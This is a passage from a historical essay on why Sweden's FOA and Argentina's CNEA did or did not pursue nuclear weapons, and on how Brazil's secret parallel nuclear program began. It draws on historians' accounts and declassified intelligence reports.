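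FOA needed the company because Sweden had too few nuclear specialists to staff a separate military program. The company's engineers wanted to produce heat and electricity from Swedish uranium, and they planned to build nearly all the same plants even if Sweden never made a bomb. FOA supplied them with research results, equipment, paid commissions and staff. In July 1950 the company hired most of FOA's nuclear physicists.

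In a later study based on the company's archives and interviews with eight participants, Jonter found that its relations with FOA were less close than the agreement suggests. When two FOA researchers proposed closer cooperation on plutonium in 1955, the company showed little interest. It did only the work FOA asked for. Secrecy also hindered cooperation, because only the company's senior managers knew the details of the weapons research. In the mid-1950s, each organization separated its first traces of plutonium without knowing how far the other had got.

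### Five studies and 100 weapons

FOA produced five main studies of a Swedish bomb between 1948 and 1965. In 1962 a group appointed to advise the Supreme Commander added a plan for 100 tactical weapons for use against an invading force. The table gives the estimates Jonter found.

| Year | Plan | First weapon | Cost in kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5–10 weapons a year | After 8 years or more | 450 million |
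| 1953 | 1–3 or 3–5 a year | Not stated; first reactor ready by 1960 | 240 or 378 million, plus running costs |
| 1955 | 3 or 5 a year | After 8–10 years | 250 or 350 million, plus running costs |
| 1957, revised 1958 | A prototype | 1966 | 120 million, for research |
| 1962 | 100 tactical weapons | 1972 | 1.1 to 2.0 billion |
| 1965 | 100 tactical weapons | 5.5 years after a decision | 1.95 billion |

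The last two estimates include the aircraft or missiles to carry the weapons, which Bhabha had left out of his broadcast. FOA's scientists advocated a weapons option, but they gave ministers long schedules and high cost estimates.

From 1953 the plans relied on heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. This suited Sweden, which had a great deal of uranium in low-grade shale and at first could not expect to buy enriched fuel abroad. Sigvard Eklund, the company's head of research, wrote the 1953 study for FOA. In 1955 Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, could draw on data that the United States had just released at a conference in Geneva, and he described a weapon weighing only about 100 kilograms. Jonter thinks Sweden was able to start a weapons program from 1955, two years earlier than other scholars had assumed.

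Yet from 1948 to 1962 the first weapon always seemed to be about eight to ten years away. Nobody had ordered the plants, and the planners had followed Ljunggren's idea of tying the weapon to civilian reactors. This required less money and fewer specialists, but the reactors kept falling behind schedule, and the military had to wait for a power company to finish them.

The first of these power reactors, at Ågesta south of Stockholm, started up in 1963 and heated a suburb. Military planners calculated that they could get 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year from it, enough for two weapons, by changing the fuel twice as often as usual. Fuel left in a reactor for long builds up a form of plutonium that is undesirable in weapons. But much of Ågesta's heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have broken a 1956 agreement between the two countries.

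The larger reactor, at Marviken, looked more promising. ASEA, the electrical manufacturer helping to build it, estimated in 1962 that the reactor could produce 125 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Its operators would also be able to change the fuel without shutting it down, a feature well suited to a bomb program. But Peter Margen, who managed ASEA's reactor projects, recalled that his team had chosen this feature for purely economic reasons. In his account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009), the military value came up in discussions with management, but his team was never instructed to provide it. If he is right, some of Sweden's weapons option came from engineers trying to make cheap electricity.

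The company decided to fuel Marviken with slightly enriched uranium from abroad for reasons of cost and safety, which would bring foreign inspection and rule out military use. Builders finished the reactor in 1968, but its cooling design turned out to be unsafe and expensive to change. The project ended in 1970 without the reactor ever running.

Sweden therefore lacked several essentials when the work stopped. It had no reprocessing plant, although the company had bought land for one at Sannäs on the west coast. It also had no stock of weapons-grade plutonium and not enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. FOA only ever handled about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium. According to former FOA researchers, the weapon design was unfinished and there was no laboratory for shaping plutonium metal. The aircraft also still needed modifying. Jonter thinks Sweden could probably have built a first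 weapon within two years of a decision in 1965. That seems optimistic, because the company's chemists expected building the reprocessing plant alone to take two and a half years.

### What counted as protection

In April 1954 Magnusson told the military leadership that Sweden would sooner or later have to seriously consider making atomic bombs. Later that year the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister, at first favoured them, but his party was divided. Its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest voice against the bomb.

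In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to wait. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough about the technical requirements, and that a decision to build weapons would complicate disarmament talks. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) recounts that Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out, but the board agreed to postpone a decision until 1958. By then FOA had done enough research for parliament to decide, and it had a program ready for either choice, but the government told parliament that the research was not far enough along.

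Politicians called this policy "freedom of action". The delay gave opponents of the bomb time to campaign. Supporters could accept it as long as research continued, because Sweden would then lose little time if the world became more dangerous. Shastri had struck a similar bargain with Bhabha, but in Sweden the public knew there was a choice to make.

The bargain depended on what counted as "protection" research. The 1958 bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons. Much of FOA's work was plainly protective. It had already set off up to 36 tons of conventional explosive to measure blast effects, and it paid a veterinary college to study radiation. But to prepare for an attack, a country also has to know what weapons an enemy could build and how they would explode, and the same calculations help it design its own. A Social Democratic committee concluded in December 1959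 that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and weapons design, and recommended a wider definition of protection.

The government then tried to limit the research anyway. Sven Andersson, the defence minister, refused FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to gather design information. He agreed to widen protection research, but his 1960 directive banned research meant to produce technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi gave FOA detailed reports on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. FOA had ordered them the previous September.

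Jonter accepts that the physics in such reports could be useful for protection against nuclear weapons. The cost estimates are harder to justify on those grounds, since knowing the cost of a Swedish plutonium factory wouldn't help protect anyone from a Soviet bomb. He concludes that FOA exceeded its permission a few times.

Jonter rejects the possible defence that FOA was acting for the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind. He argues that there was little point in having a directive if a change of client was enough to make the work legitimate. He thinks ministers must have known what FOA was doing, because they were waiting for the results. From mid-1962 the government left the ban out of its instructions. Jonter suspects the government did not dare ask parliament for permission to go further, because parliament would probably have refused.

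FOA's scientists, then, were probably not deceiving the ministers they worked for. Ministers wanted the information without having to defend a decision to gather it, and calling the work "protection" let the scientists do the research and spared ministers that defense.

### How the option lapsed

To keep the option open, Sweden needed reactors that could make the plutonium as well as research, and AB Atomenergi's engineers kept finding that the dual-purpose plan was poor. Between 1958 and 1964 they wrote eight reports for FOA on the choice of reactor. In the first, they favoured a reactor built only for weapons plutonium, because the constant fuel changes needed to make it would spoil the economics of a power station. They reached the same conclusion in the last. A purely military reactor would have been much harder to present as a by-product of the energy program.

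Money was also a problem. At a meeting in October 1960, Harry Brynielsson, the company's managing director, questioned whether it should pay 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant that would also serve the military. Magnusson answered that the money was unlikely to come from the defence budget either. European countries were planning a shared plant in Belgium that Sweden could use for civilian fuel, so the company had little reason to hurry.

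The United States then made the Swedish approach look expensive by cutting the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, from the late 1950s. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. Jonter describes the price cut as a deliberate policy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a plutonium chemist who had worked on FOA's program, asked Glenn Seaborg whether the low price had a political purpose. Seaborg said it didn't and asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb.

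Swedish industry based its decisions on price. According to Andreas Persbo's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), ASEA had once wanted a Swedish bomb because it expected the project to bring more reactor orders. In 1965 a private group of power companies ordered a light-water reactor from ASEA for Sweden's first commercial nuclear power station. By then, civilian planners had stopped taking military needs into account.

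Public opinion had also turned against the bomb. Support fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%. A petition signed in 1958 by 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders grew into a national campaign, which sent prominent academics to argue against the bomb in public debates. Erlander had private doubts from 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden less safe.

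The armed forces split over money. The army and navy feared that the air force would receive most of the nuclear budget, while some air force officers worried that they would lose their new fighter if Sweden built a bomb. Sweden also depended on American missile technology, and by 1960 the US government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. Some officers came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway.

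In 1965 the Supreme Commander no longer asked for weapons. His staff wanted to keep the option alive by designing plants in advance and storing heavy water and uranium, at a cost of about 50 million kronor. FOA prepared a corresponding research plan and asked for 6 million. The government gave it 3 million for general defence studies. Jonter treats this 1966 budget decision as the practical end of the Swedish bomb, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer build one at a reasonable cost or in a reasonable time. Postponing the decision had cost little while the civilian program was supplying the plants, but ministers declined to pay for further postponement once it stopped supplying them.

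Parliament agreed in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August. The treaty made it much harder to reverse the government's earlier decision.

Scientists and engineers were responsible for only some of these pressures. FOA's leaders kept asking for wider permission. The company's engineers acted as brakes unintentionally when they reported that dual-purpose reactors were uneconomic and chose enriched fuel for Marviken, while the academics who campaigned did so deliberately. The split among the Social Democrats, the rivalry between the armed services, American policy and the treaty all came from elsewhere.

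The engineers made a bomb more expensive, but Sweden could probably still have afforded one. In 1962 the Supreme Commander's advisers had estimated that 100 weapons would cost about 5% of the defence budget over ten years, and the cheapest version of their plan used a purely military reactor. A government with public support could have bought such a reactor. Even if Marviken had kept its natural uranium, ministers would still have faced a hostile public and the bill for a reprocessing plant. In his study of the company, Jonter similarly concludes that there were other ways to make the plutonium, but politicians would not pay for them.

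FOA may have unintentionally acted as a brake. In 1957 supporters of the bomb slightly outnumbered opponents, and the Conservative party was pressing for it. Without research to keep these supporters patient, Erlander might have had to decide while opinion was still closely divided. Nobody can be sure he would have approved the bomb, since either decision could have split his party. But the delay lasted long enough for the public, the armed forces and Erlander to change their minds.

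### Disarmament work and the charge of 1985

FOA's experts were advising Sweden's disarmament delegation in Geneva by 1966, before the weapons research had ended. After 1968 many of them moved to full-time disarmament work, where they could use their knowledge of weapons to help negotiators. They helped draft a treaty proposal that Sweden presented in 1983, and in the 1990s they worked on a station in eastern Russia that monitors radioactivity in the air. Eklund, who had written the 1953 study, later led the IAEA for twenty years.

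FOA closed its plutonium laboratory in 1972, two years after Sweden ratified the treaty. That same year, FOA carried out ten explosions involving plutonium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*, FOA later said the explosions tested how ordinary explosives affect plutonium, and that the plutonium itself did not detonate.

The explanation came in April 1985, after the journalist Christer Larsson published a series in the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*. Larsson alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and FOA researchers had defied parliament by secretly preparing for a bomb, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon. The defence minister, Anders Thunborg, denied that Sweden had nuclear weapons and appointed Olof Forssberg, his ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate.

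Forssberg reported in 1987 that FOA had always followed the government's rules and that the government had kept parliament informed. He acknowledged that until 1968 an important secondary motive for the research had been to preserve Sweden's freedom to make nuclear weapons. In his reading, parliament had banned only work aimed directly at designing a bomb and had accepted that protection research would reveal something about how to build one.

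Jonter takes a position between the two. He rejects Larsson's figure of six months because Sweden had no reprocessing plant, and he points out that parliament's defence committee was entitled to see the secret files, though most members never looked at them. But he disagrees with Forssberg that FOA always stayed within its limits. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate paid for his research because it wanted to show the IAEA that all weapons work had stopped. That is a reason for some caution, although his finding against FOA was not a convenient one for a government agency to publish.

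Wilhelm Agrell, another Swedish historian, published a broader account in 2002 that covers politics and military planning as well as technology. Jonter notes that Agrell did not use AB Atomenergi's archives, while his own work covers the company's work for FOA in more detail. The two also give different weight to signs of a secret understanding with Washington. Agrell points out that in the later 1960s Sweden lengthened several runways enough for strategic bombers, which its air force did not have. Jonter agrees that Swedish officers believed in American protection, but he has found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government it would help.

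Persbo, who draws on Agrell, Larsson and a Swedish radio documentary, calls the protection research a systematic offensive program. Jonter argued in 2001 that Sweden never had a weapons program, because no government had decided to start one. The evidence fits Jonter's earlier description better, since much of FOA's work really was about protection and many of the plants were never built. By 2019, however, Jonter was writing of Sweden's "nuclear weapons program" and describing protection research as, in practice, a cover for technical preparations.

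## Why Argentina's atomic agency pursued enrichment but not a bomb

In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake, had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. The claim came from Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who had won Perón's confidence. Perón had founded the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) the year before. It was originally meant to provide administrative support for Richter's work, according to *Cultura tecnológico-política sectorial en contexto semiperiférico* (Hurtado 2012), a history of the Argentine program.

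In 1952 a group of Argentine scientists inspected Richter's laboratory and found no evidence of fusion. Perón accepted their finding, although it embarrassed him, and ended the project. He had people who could check Richter's claims, whereas few people in India could check Bhabha's prices when he broadcast them. One of the reviewers, José Antonio Balseiro, later became the first director of a physics institute that the CNEA and a university opened near Huemul in 1955. Another, Mario Báncora, ran the CNEA's reactor division.

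After the affair, Perón moved nuclear work from the army to the navy and put his naval aide, Captain Pedro Iraolagoitía, in charge. The retired Argentine ambassador Carasales (1999) acknowledges in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* that Iraolagoitía was an airman who knew nothing about nuclear matters. But under him the program trained local scientists instead of relying on one foreigner, and in 1955 Argentina presented 37 papers at the UN's atomic energy conference in Geneva.

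The political scientist Emanuel Adler thinks the Richter fiasco was one reason the government made nuclear energy a priority. His *State Institutions, Ideology, and Autonomous Technological Development* describes how the CNEA hired every qualified person, whether or not they supported Perón, and continued to do so under later governments. Argentine universities were much less sheltered from politics. When a military government took control of them in 1966, about 15% of the professors in Buenos Aires resigned, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Scientific and Technological Base of Selected Foreign Countries* (1976).

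### An agency that outlasted its governments

The CNEA had only four presidents in its first thirty years. One of them, Admiral Oscar Quihillalt, ran it for eighteen years, during which Argentina had eight presidents. The agency reported directly to the head of state, who could overrule its opponents in other ministries, and it had no rival in nuclear work.

The CNEA also made most of its own policy. In Adler's account, its staff decided what they wanted to do and then persuaded the country's leaders, who often found the subject too technical to judge. Sheinin (2005), in *Nuclear Development and the Shaping of an Independent Argentine Foreign Policy, 1950-1990*, approvingly quotes the political scientist Etel Solingen, who called the CNEA a "maverick agency" that exploited political chaos to impose its own agenda.

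The agency did not always get its way. In the late 1950s President Arturo Frondizi cut its budget by almost half, although he had declared the nuclear program of high national interest. The Secretariat of Energy, which favoured hydroelectric dams, opposed building any nuclear power station. The CNEA's planners wanted a first station of 500 to 550 megawatts but had to fight hard for one of about 300. In 1978 the hydroelectric lobby persuaded the government to halve the number of reactors planned by the end of the century.

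Naval officers led the CNEA until 1983, but it isn't clear how much the navy influenced it. Carasales writes that civilian scientists made up its directorate and made decisions collectively. CNEA officials told him that the navy had only once shown interest in a specific project, a small submarine reactor that was never finished. The Defense Intelligence Agency instead described a five-man board with members from the army, navy, air force and civilian sectors. Carasales relied on officials with a reason to play down the navy's part, while the American report makes the implausible claim that the number of scientists and engineers in Argentina fell from one million to 300,000 in a single year. Adler, who had less at stake, thinks some officers wanted a weapons option but that the project's civilian character held the scientists together and gave it wide public support.

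### Sabato's plan for industry

Jorge Sabato, who took over the CNEA's metallurgy department in 1955, gave the agency much of its purpose. He thought a poor and unstable country could reduce its dependence on foreign technology without waiting for its economy to change, if its engineers learned by building things. His department would study metallurgy for all of Argentine industry, because a nuclear industry would need capable suppliers.

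Sabato's first large test was a research reactor. The CNEA could have bought one, but in 1957 its staff began building their own from an American design. His group offered to make the fuel, although it had neither the equipment nor the knowledge. The reactor started up in January 1958 with parts from 32 Argentine companies, and the CNEA soon sold its method of making the fuel to a German firm. In 1961 Sabato and a manufacturers' association set up a service to solve technical problems for metalworking companies, which had received 280 enquiries by 1964.

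He applied the same approach to Argentina's first power station, Atucha I. The CNEA insisted on doing the feasibility study itself, although Sabato later admitted that his colleagues "did not even know what a feasibility study was". The agency announced that it would consider only offers that gave local industry a large part, and in 1967 it received 17 offers from foreign companies. It chose the German company Siemens, which offered to finance the whole cost. Sixteen CNEA technicians went to work at Siemens in Germany so that they would understand every part of the plant. Estimates of the Argentine companies' share of the work range from a third to two-fifths. The station opened in March 1974.

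Atucha I ran on natural uranium, which Argentina mined. After a public argument in 1972 that reached the newspapers and television, the government chose natural uranium again for a second station, at Embalse. Eighty CNEA scientists and engineers had assessed the bids. France was then abandoning natural uranium for cheaper reactors using enriched fuel, so Argentina was paying extra for independence. That independence was incomplete, because the 300 tons of heavy water for Atucha I came from the United States.

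The choice also suited plutonium production, as similar choices had at Marcoule and Marviken. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought this might have influenced the decision but considered fuel supply the more likely reason. The industrial explanation is convincing because Sabato had pursued the same policy since the 1950s in fields unrelated to weapons, such as metalworking.

Exports also became part of the CNEA's mission. It sent experts to other Latin American countries in the 1960s and agreed in 1977 to build a nuclear research centre in Peru. Argentine companies later built research reactors in Algeria and Egypt. According to Carasales, Argentina required its customers to accept international safeguards and promise peaceful use, although it refused them on plants it had built without foreign help.

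### Expansion and terror after 1976

The armed forces seized power in March 1976 and put Carlos Castro Madero, a naval captain with a doctorate in physics from the institute at Bariloche, in charge of the CNEA. Within months, he was talking of investing $5.5 billion over ten years. A 1979 decree approved four more power reactors and an industrial heavy water plant, and the agency's annual budget passed $1 billion the next year. Meanwhile, the junta's economists were opening Argentina to imports, which badly hurt its smaller manufacturers. Hurtado explains this contradiction as a bargain within the regime, in which free-market officials tolerated large state projects and military nationalists tolerated the economic reforms. The nuclear contracts increasingly went to a few large, well-connected companies rather than to the small firms Sabato had wanted to help.

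The same government kidnapped and murdered thousands of people, including scientists. Historians disagree about how well the CNEA protected its staff. Sheinin and Figallo (2001), in *Nuclear Politics in Cold War Argentina*, accept that several employees were victims of the regime's violence, but they find that the agency's leaders refused to dismiss scientists for their political views and protected a number of researchers. But Hurtado, using a 2006 human rights report, writes that 25 members of the CNEA were kidnapped, 15 of whom are still missing, and that more than 200 were dismissed.

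Both accounts may be partly true, since managers can save some colleagues while others disappear. But 200 dismissals are hard to reconcile with a general refusal to dismiss people, and Hurtado's figures come from a later and more specific investigation. The CNEA seems to have been safer than a university, and its managers probably did save some people. But its independence depended on the president's favour, so they had little power against his own security forces. Castro Madero never mentioned state terror in public, either in office or in his later writing.

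Sabato, who had left the agency about ten years earlier, was more outspoken. In March 1982, while the junta was still in power, he published eleven questions about the CNEA's plan to bury nuclear waste. He wrote that a group of professionals could not justify an authoritarian act by being technically right, and that Argentines had lived under authoritarian rule so long that they had forgotten they had rights.

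### The secret plant at Pilcaniyeu

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 caused problems for the CNEA almost immediately. Canada was supplying the Embalse reactor and had promised to transfer the full technology, including the method of making its fuel. Because India had used a Canadian reactor to make its plutonium, Canada demanded stricter safeguards and eventually withheld the technology. Báncora complained that the Indian bomb had done nothing for Argentina except complicate its scientists' lives terribly.

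The United States then tightened its own rules. Argentina's power stations did not need enriched uranium, but its research reactors did, and so did the one it had agreed to build in Peru. Washington responded to that agreement by refusing to supply the fuel. In 1980 two CNEA officials went to Moscow to try to buy highly enriched uranium for making medical and industrial isotopes, but the Soviet Union also insisted that Argentina first join the NPT.

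By then, the CNEA's leaders had started a secret enrichment program. INVAP, a state company that grew out of the agency in 1976, developed a plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia for $62.5 million. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method than centrifuges, in which pumps force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through the barriers slightly more often.

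Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian, won the presidential election in October 1983, after defeat in the Falklands War had discredited the junta. He learned about the plant only after his victory and asked the outgoing government to reveal it before he took office. Castro Madero announced it on 18 November. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983), written less than three weeks later, called the announcement a surprise. The CNEA had hidden an enrichment plant even though Argentina had two working power stations and had received years of American attention, which is evidence against Miller's argument that civilian energy programs make secret work easier to detect.

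The plant was not yet a practical source of bomb material. According to a Wilson Center summary, the CIA concluded in 1985 that Argentina had shown its method worked but would not have the plant fully operating until 1987 or 1988. Even so, it was the kind of plant that foreign governments had been worrying about.

### Whether Argentina wanted a bomb

John Redick, an American specialist in Latin American nuclear programs, wrote in 1975 that Argentina's program was disturbingly similar to India's. Both countries had excellent specialists, natural-uranium reactors and enough experience to manage without foreign technology. He found it hard to avoid concluding that Argentina had designed each step to allow a quick move to weapons.

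Argentina's diplomacy strengthened this suspicion. The country refused to join the NPT and did not ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, until 1994. When it signed that treaty in 1967, it declared that members could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to weapons. It also rejected inspections that would cover its entire program.

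Carasales spent much of his career defending these policies, so he is partisan, but well informed. Argentine officials considered the NPT unfair because it let five countries keep their weapons while restricting everyone else's technology. Refusing general inspections also helped in negotiations. CNEA officials told him that they could give a hesitant supplier a choice between selling Argentina the equipment with inspections and having Argentina build its own without them. He admits that the policy on peaceful nuclear explosions is harder to explain, because Argentina had no project that needed one.

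Hymans (2009) goes further in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, finding hardly any significant figure in Argentine politics who wanted a bomb. He describes the country's leaders as "sportsmanlike" nationalists, proud enough to resent foreign restrictions but who considered an Argentine bomb strategically absurd. He argues that foreign pressure before the 1990s mainly encouraged Argentina to develop the technologies other countries were trying to deny it. The history of Pilcaniyeu supports him on this point, since the CNEA tried to buy enriched uranium abroad even while developing its own supply.

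Aaron Karp of Old Dominion University replied to Carasales in *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), an exchange of letters between them. Karp accepts that Argentina was never determined to build a bomb and that no government ordered one. But he thinks powerful groups wanted to keep the option and were developing it as technology became available. He points to the navy's leadership of the program, the effort to control every stage of nuclear fuel production, and the air force's Condor-2 ballistic missile, which he considers hard to explain without a nuclear warhead. He attributes the program's slowdown in the 1980s to a shortage of money and foreign technology rather than to opposition from Alfonsín. He also warns that requiring proof of a decision to build a bomb would have meant clearing North Korea in the early 1990s.

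Karp's warning is sensible for inspectors, who have to act before they can be certain, but it is less useful for judging what Argentina intended. A country that wanted technological independence would have built many of the same plants as one that wanted a weapons option. The missile is weak evidence about the CNEA because it belonged to a faction of a different military service, and Carasales never heard policymakers discuss putting a nuclear weapon on it.

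Work on the weapon itself would be better evidence. A bomb program needs people to design the explosive charges, detonators and metal parts. The Defense Intelligence Agency looked for such work in Argentina and found no sign of it. The agency concluded in a February 1976 report that weapons were a "very low priority" for both the government and the scientific community. It judged that Argentina had the resources to build a bomb but would need at least five years to develop the weapon technology.

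The report also noted that about two-thirds of the CNEA's publications from 1971 to 1974 concerned uses of radiation in medicine and biochemistry. This evidence is less persuasive, because scientists designing a bomb would not publish their results. The analysts believed the Argentine government was keeping open the option of building a bomb, which a Peronist member of Congress had recently proposed. But they thought the government was unlikely to make it a priority without outside pressure, for example from Brazil.

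The report came out a month before the coup and years before anyone outside Argentina knew about Pilcaniyeu, so it can't show what the junta wanted. A later American assessment, from September 1982, found no military component in the nuclear program, according to the Wilson Center's *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falklands Defeat* (1982). But it also expressed "great uncertainty" about Argentina's intentions and judged that military leaders were "emotionally" interested in a weapons option, though less able to pursue one after the Falklands War, according to another Wilson Center summary. By 1984, when they knew about the enrichment plant, American analysts were more confident that Argentina had no program "to develop or test nuclear explosives", as quoted by the Wilson Center.

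Alfonsín's behaviour is at least as informative. He had no reason to protect the junta's secrets, and he had promised to review the whole nuclear program. If he had found a bomb project, he could have used it to discredit the armed forces further. Instead he kept most of the nuclear policy he had inherited, though with less money. A 1984 newspaper article described Castro Madero as a consultant to the presidency.

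Some uncertainty remains about the years of military rule. Dunlap (2017), in *Parallel Power Play*, a history of the Argentine and Brazilian programs, concludes that neither government seriously pursued a weapon, but the book's abstract refers to "early-stage weapons development programs" that both countries had ended by 1995. Dunlap reports that Argentina's foreign ministry still restricts its files on sensitive technology from the 1970s and 1980s, and that scholars disagree about how far the two countries got.

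Argentina probably had no bomb program, as Hymans argues, but Karp is right that it had more than a power program. The best evidence for Karp's view comes from Carasales himself, who writes that officials always tacitly assumed Argentina would have to follow if Brazil exploded a nuclear device. This would explain why Argentina defended a right to peaceful explosions that it had no plans to use. It was keeping an incomplete weapons option, mainly as insurance against Brazil. Miller's dataset therefore seems to overstate Argentina's effort by counting it as a country that pursued weapons.

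### A brake, or an agency with other plans

None of these accounts describes an Argentine president ordering a bomb and the CNEA refusing or delaying. The agency was therefore not a brake in the way Sarabhai was in India. Its scientists may have had moral objections, but the outcome did not depend on them.

People at the CNEA, Argentina's atomic agency, had strong professional reasons to avoid a bomb. A nuclear test would have endangered the foreign contracts, heavy water supplies and export business they had spent years building. India's test had already hurt them, and an Argentine test would have done far more damage. It would also have risked the broad political support that protected the agency, because people who liked nuclear power as a national achievement did not necessarily want a weapon. The CNEA already had the money, prestige and interesting technical work that scientists in Sagan's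 domestic politics model hope to get from a bomb.

These reasons may have mattered most between 1976 and 1982. The junta included men who were attracted to nuclear weapons, spent heavily on the CNEA and were reckless enough to invade the Falklands. If Castro Madero had lobbied for a bomb as Bhabha did, he might well have found a sponsor. The junta might still have refused, since Argentina's security gave it little reason to build one. But pressure from an atomic agency is one of the usual ways a government comes to want a bomb, and the CNEA did not apply it.

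The CNEA also brought Argentina closer to a bomb. It developed enrichment without inspections, began building a plant to separate plutonium, and trained the staff to run both. The CIA pointed out in 1985 that these facilities could support a weapons program. Unlike Sweden, Argentina was building the plants but had no known bomb design. If Brazil had tested a device in the mid-1980s and Argentina's president had wanted to respond, the CNEA's pursuit of independence would have made the wait for a bomb much shorter.

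Brazil did not test a bomb, and *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* recounts that nuclear officials in the two countries had begun to cooperate before their governments signed an agreement in 1980. Argentina accepted inspections of its whole program in 1991 and joined the NPT in 1995. Carasales gives most of the credit to President Carlos Menem, who wanted a close alliance with the United States. He also thinks it helped that Menem's government gave the main responsibility to the foreign ministry instead of the nuclear authorities. By then, the CNEA had lost much of its budget and authority and could no longer insist on the independence it had defended for forty years.

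## How Brazil's navy ran a secret program and physicists opposed it

Brazil, the neighbour Argentina was guarding against, had two nuclear programs by the end of 1979. In the official one, West German companies were helping to build power stations under international inspection. The other, which Brazilians later called the parallel program, was secret and had no inspectors. The country's leading physicists had complained for four years that the German deal would keep Brazil dependent on foreigners. Military officers used the same complaint to justify the secret program, which many of those physicists tried to expose throughout the 1980s.

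### Why Brazil started a second program

Some Brazilian officers had wanted an independent nuclear industry since the 1940s. In 1947 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who represented Brazil on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a national program. Brazil was supplying the United States with sands containing nuclear minerals, and he wanted technology in exchange for each shipment. President Getúlio Vargas approved his plan in 1953, and Álvaro Alberto arranged to buy centrifuges from West Germany. The United States blocked the deal at first (Cirincione, 2004, *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program*). The machines arrived in 1957, according to Patti (2014), *O Programa Nuclear Brasileiro*, a collection of interviews with people who shaped the program. By then Álvaro Alberto had left his post, and a new government had chosen to cooperate with Washington.

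The United States then supplied a research reactor and kept control of its fuel. José Israel Vargas, a nuclear chemist who later became science minister, told interviewers in 2010 that this had been very shrewd, because it left Brazilian scientists "playing with neutrons" when they might have been seeking independence. In 1971 Brazil ordered its first nuclear power station, Angra I, from the American company Westinghouse. The station brought almost no new technology and also needed American fuel. Many physicists would have preferred reactors that ran on natural uranium, as Argentina's did.

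In 1974 the United States revised its contracts for supplying reactor fuel, and President Ernesto Geisel, an army general, looked for another partner. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to provide eight power reactors and the technology to make and reprocess their fuel, all under IAEA safeguards. In a secret address, later declassified and reported by MercoPress (2013), Geisel argued that Brazil needed the technology for a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would also let it develop its own weapon if necessary.

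The government had not consulted the country's best-known nuclear physicists. The Brazilian Physical Society questioned whether a country with so much unused hydroelectric power needed a nuclear program of that size. But its president, José Goldemberg of the University of São Paulo, gave the agreement qualified support because it at least promised to transfer technology, according to *O Programa Nuclear e a Construção da Democracia* (Chaves 2014), a history of opposition to the program.

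That promise soon looked weak. Goldemberg recalled that the Germans had first offered centrifuges, but substituted the jet nozzle after the Americans objected. The jet nozzle method separates uranium by forcing gas at high speed through curved channels. It used a lot of electricity and had worked only in the laboratory. In 1977 the government sent Goldemberg, Vargas and another physicist, Oscar Sala, to inspect the German installations. Goldemberg thought the jet nozzle laboratory looked half abandoned. The three put this in their report to Geisel, who ignored it.

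The government also antagonized scientists who might have helped it. The state nuclear company, Nuclebrás, barred its staff from taking part in public debates. In 1977 ministers refused to fund the annual meeting of the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science (SBPC), which had become a forum for criticism of the agreement. The scientists met anyway, on a campus lent by a Catholic university. A Senate inquiry opened in 1978 and heard evidence that Brazil was receiving little technology from the Germans.

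One of the gaps was uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. West Germany had promised Brazil the technology to make it but did not have it, and Brazil failed to get it from France or Britain. In March 1979, in the last days of his presidency, Geisel approved a working group on producing the gas at home. Its members preferred a project separate from the German agreement, and the National Security Council had approved the separate project by June. The Wilson Center dates the decision to establish a secret program earlier, to 1978.

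Chaves finds that the jet nozzle's defects, which Goldemberg had pointed out in 1975, became an important argument for the secret program. He also thinks the Senate inquiry helped persuade officials that the German agreement would not make Brazil independent. The physicists therefore contributed to a program they later opposed. But they were probably not decisive, because the government would have discovered without them that the gas technology was missing. American pressure on West Germany to cancel the agreement was another strong reason to work alone.

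### What each service was building

The National Security Council coordinated the program, and the three armed services shared the work with CNEN, Brazil's atomic agency. In February 1985, a month before the generals gave up power, the council's secretary-general, General Danilo Venturini, sent the president a memorandum on the projects (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Exposição de Motivos no. 011/85*, 1985). The middle columns of this table follow Chaves's summary of the memorandum.

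| Body | Project | Aim | Connection with a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Ciclone | Centrifuge enrichment and a demonstration plant | Could make uranium for fuel or weapons |
| Navy | Remo | A reactor to drive submarines | None directly |
| Air force | Solimões | Laser enrichment and "peaceful" explosives using enriched uranium | Direct |
| Army | Atlântico | Pure graphite and a small natural-uranium reactor | The reactor could make plutonium |
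| CNEN | Supporting work | Uranium compounds, uranium alloys, electronics and reprocessing | Reprocessing could supply the plutonium |

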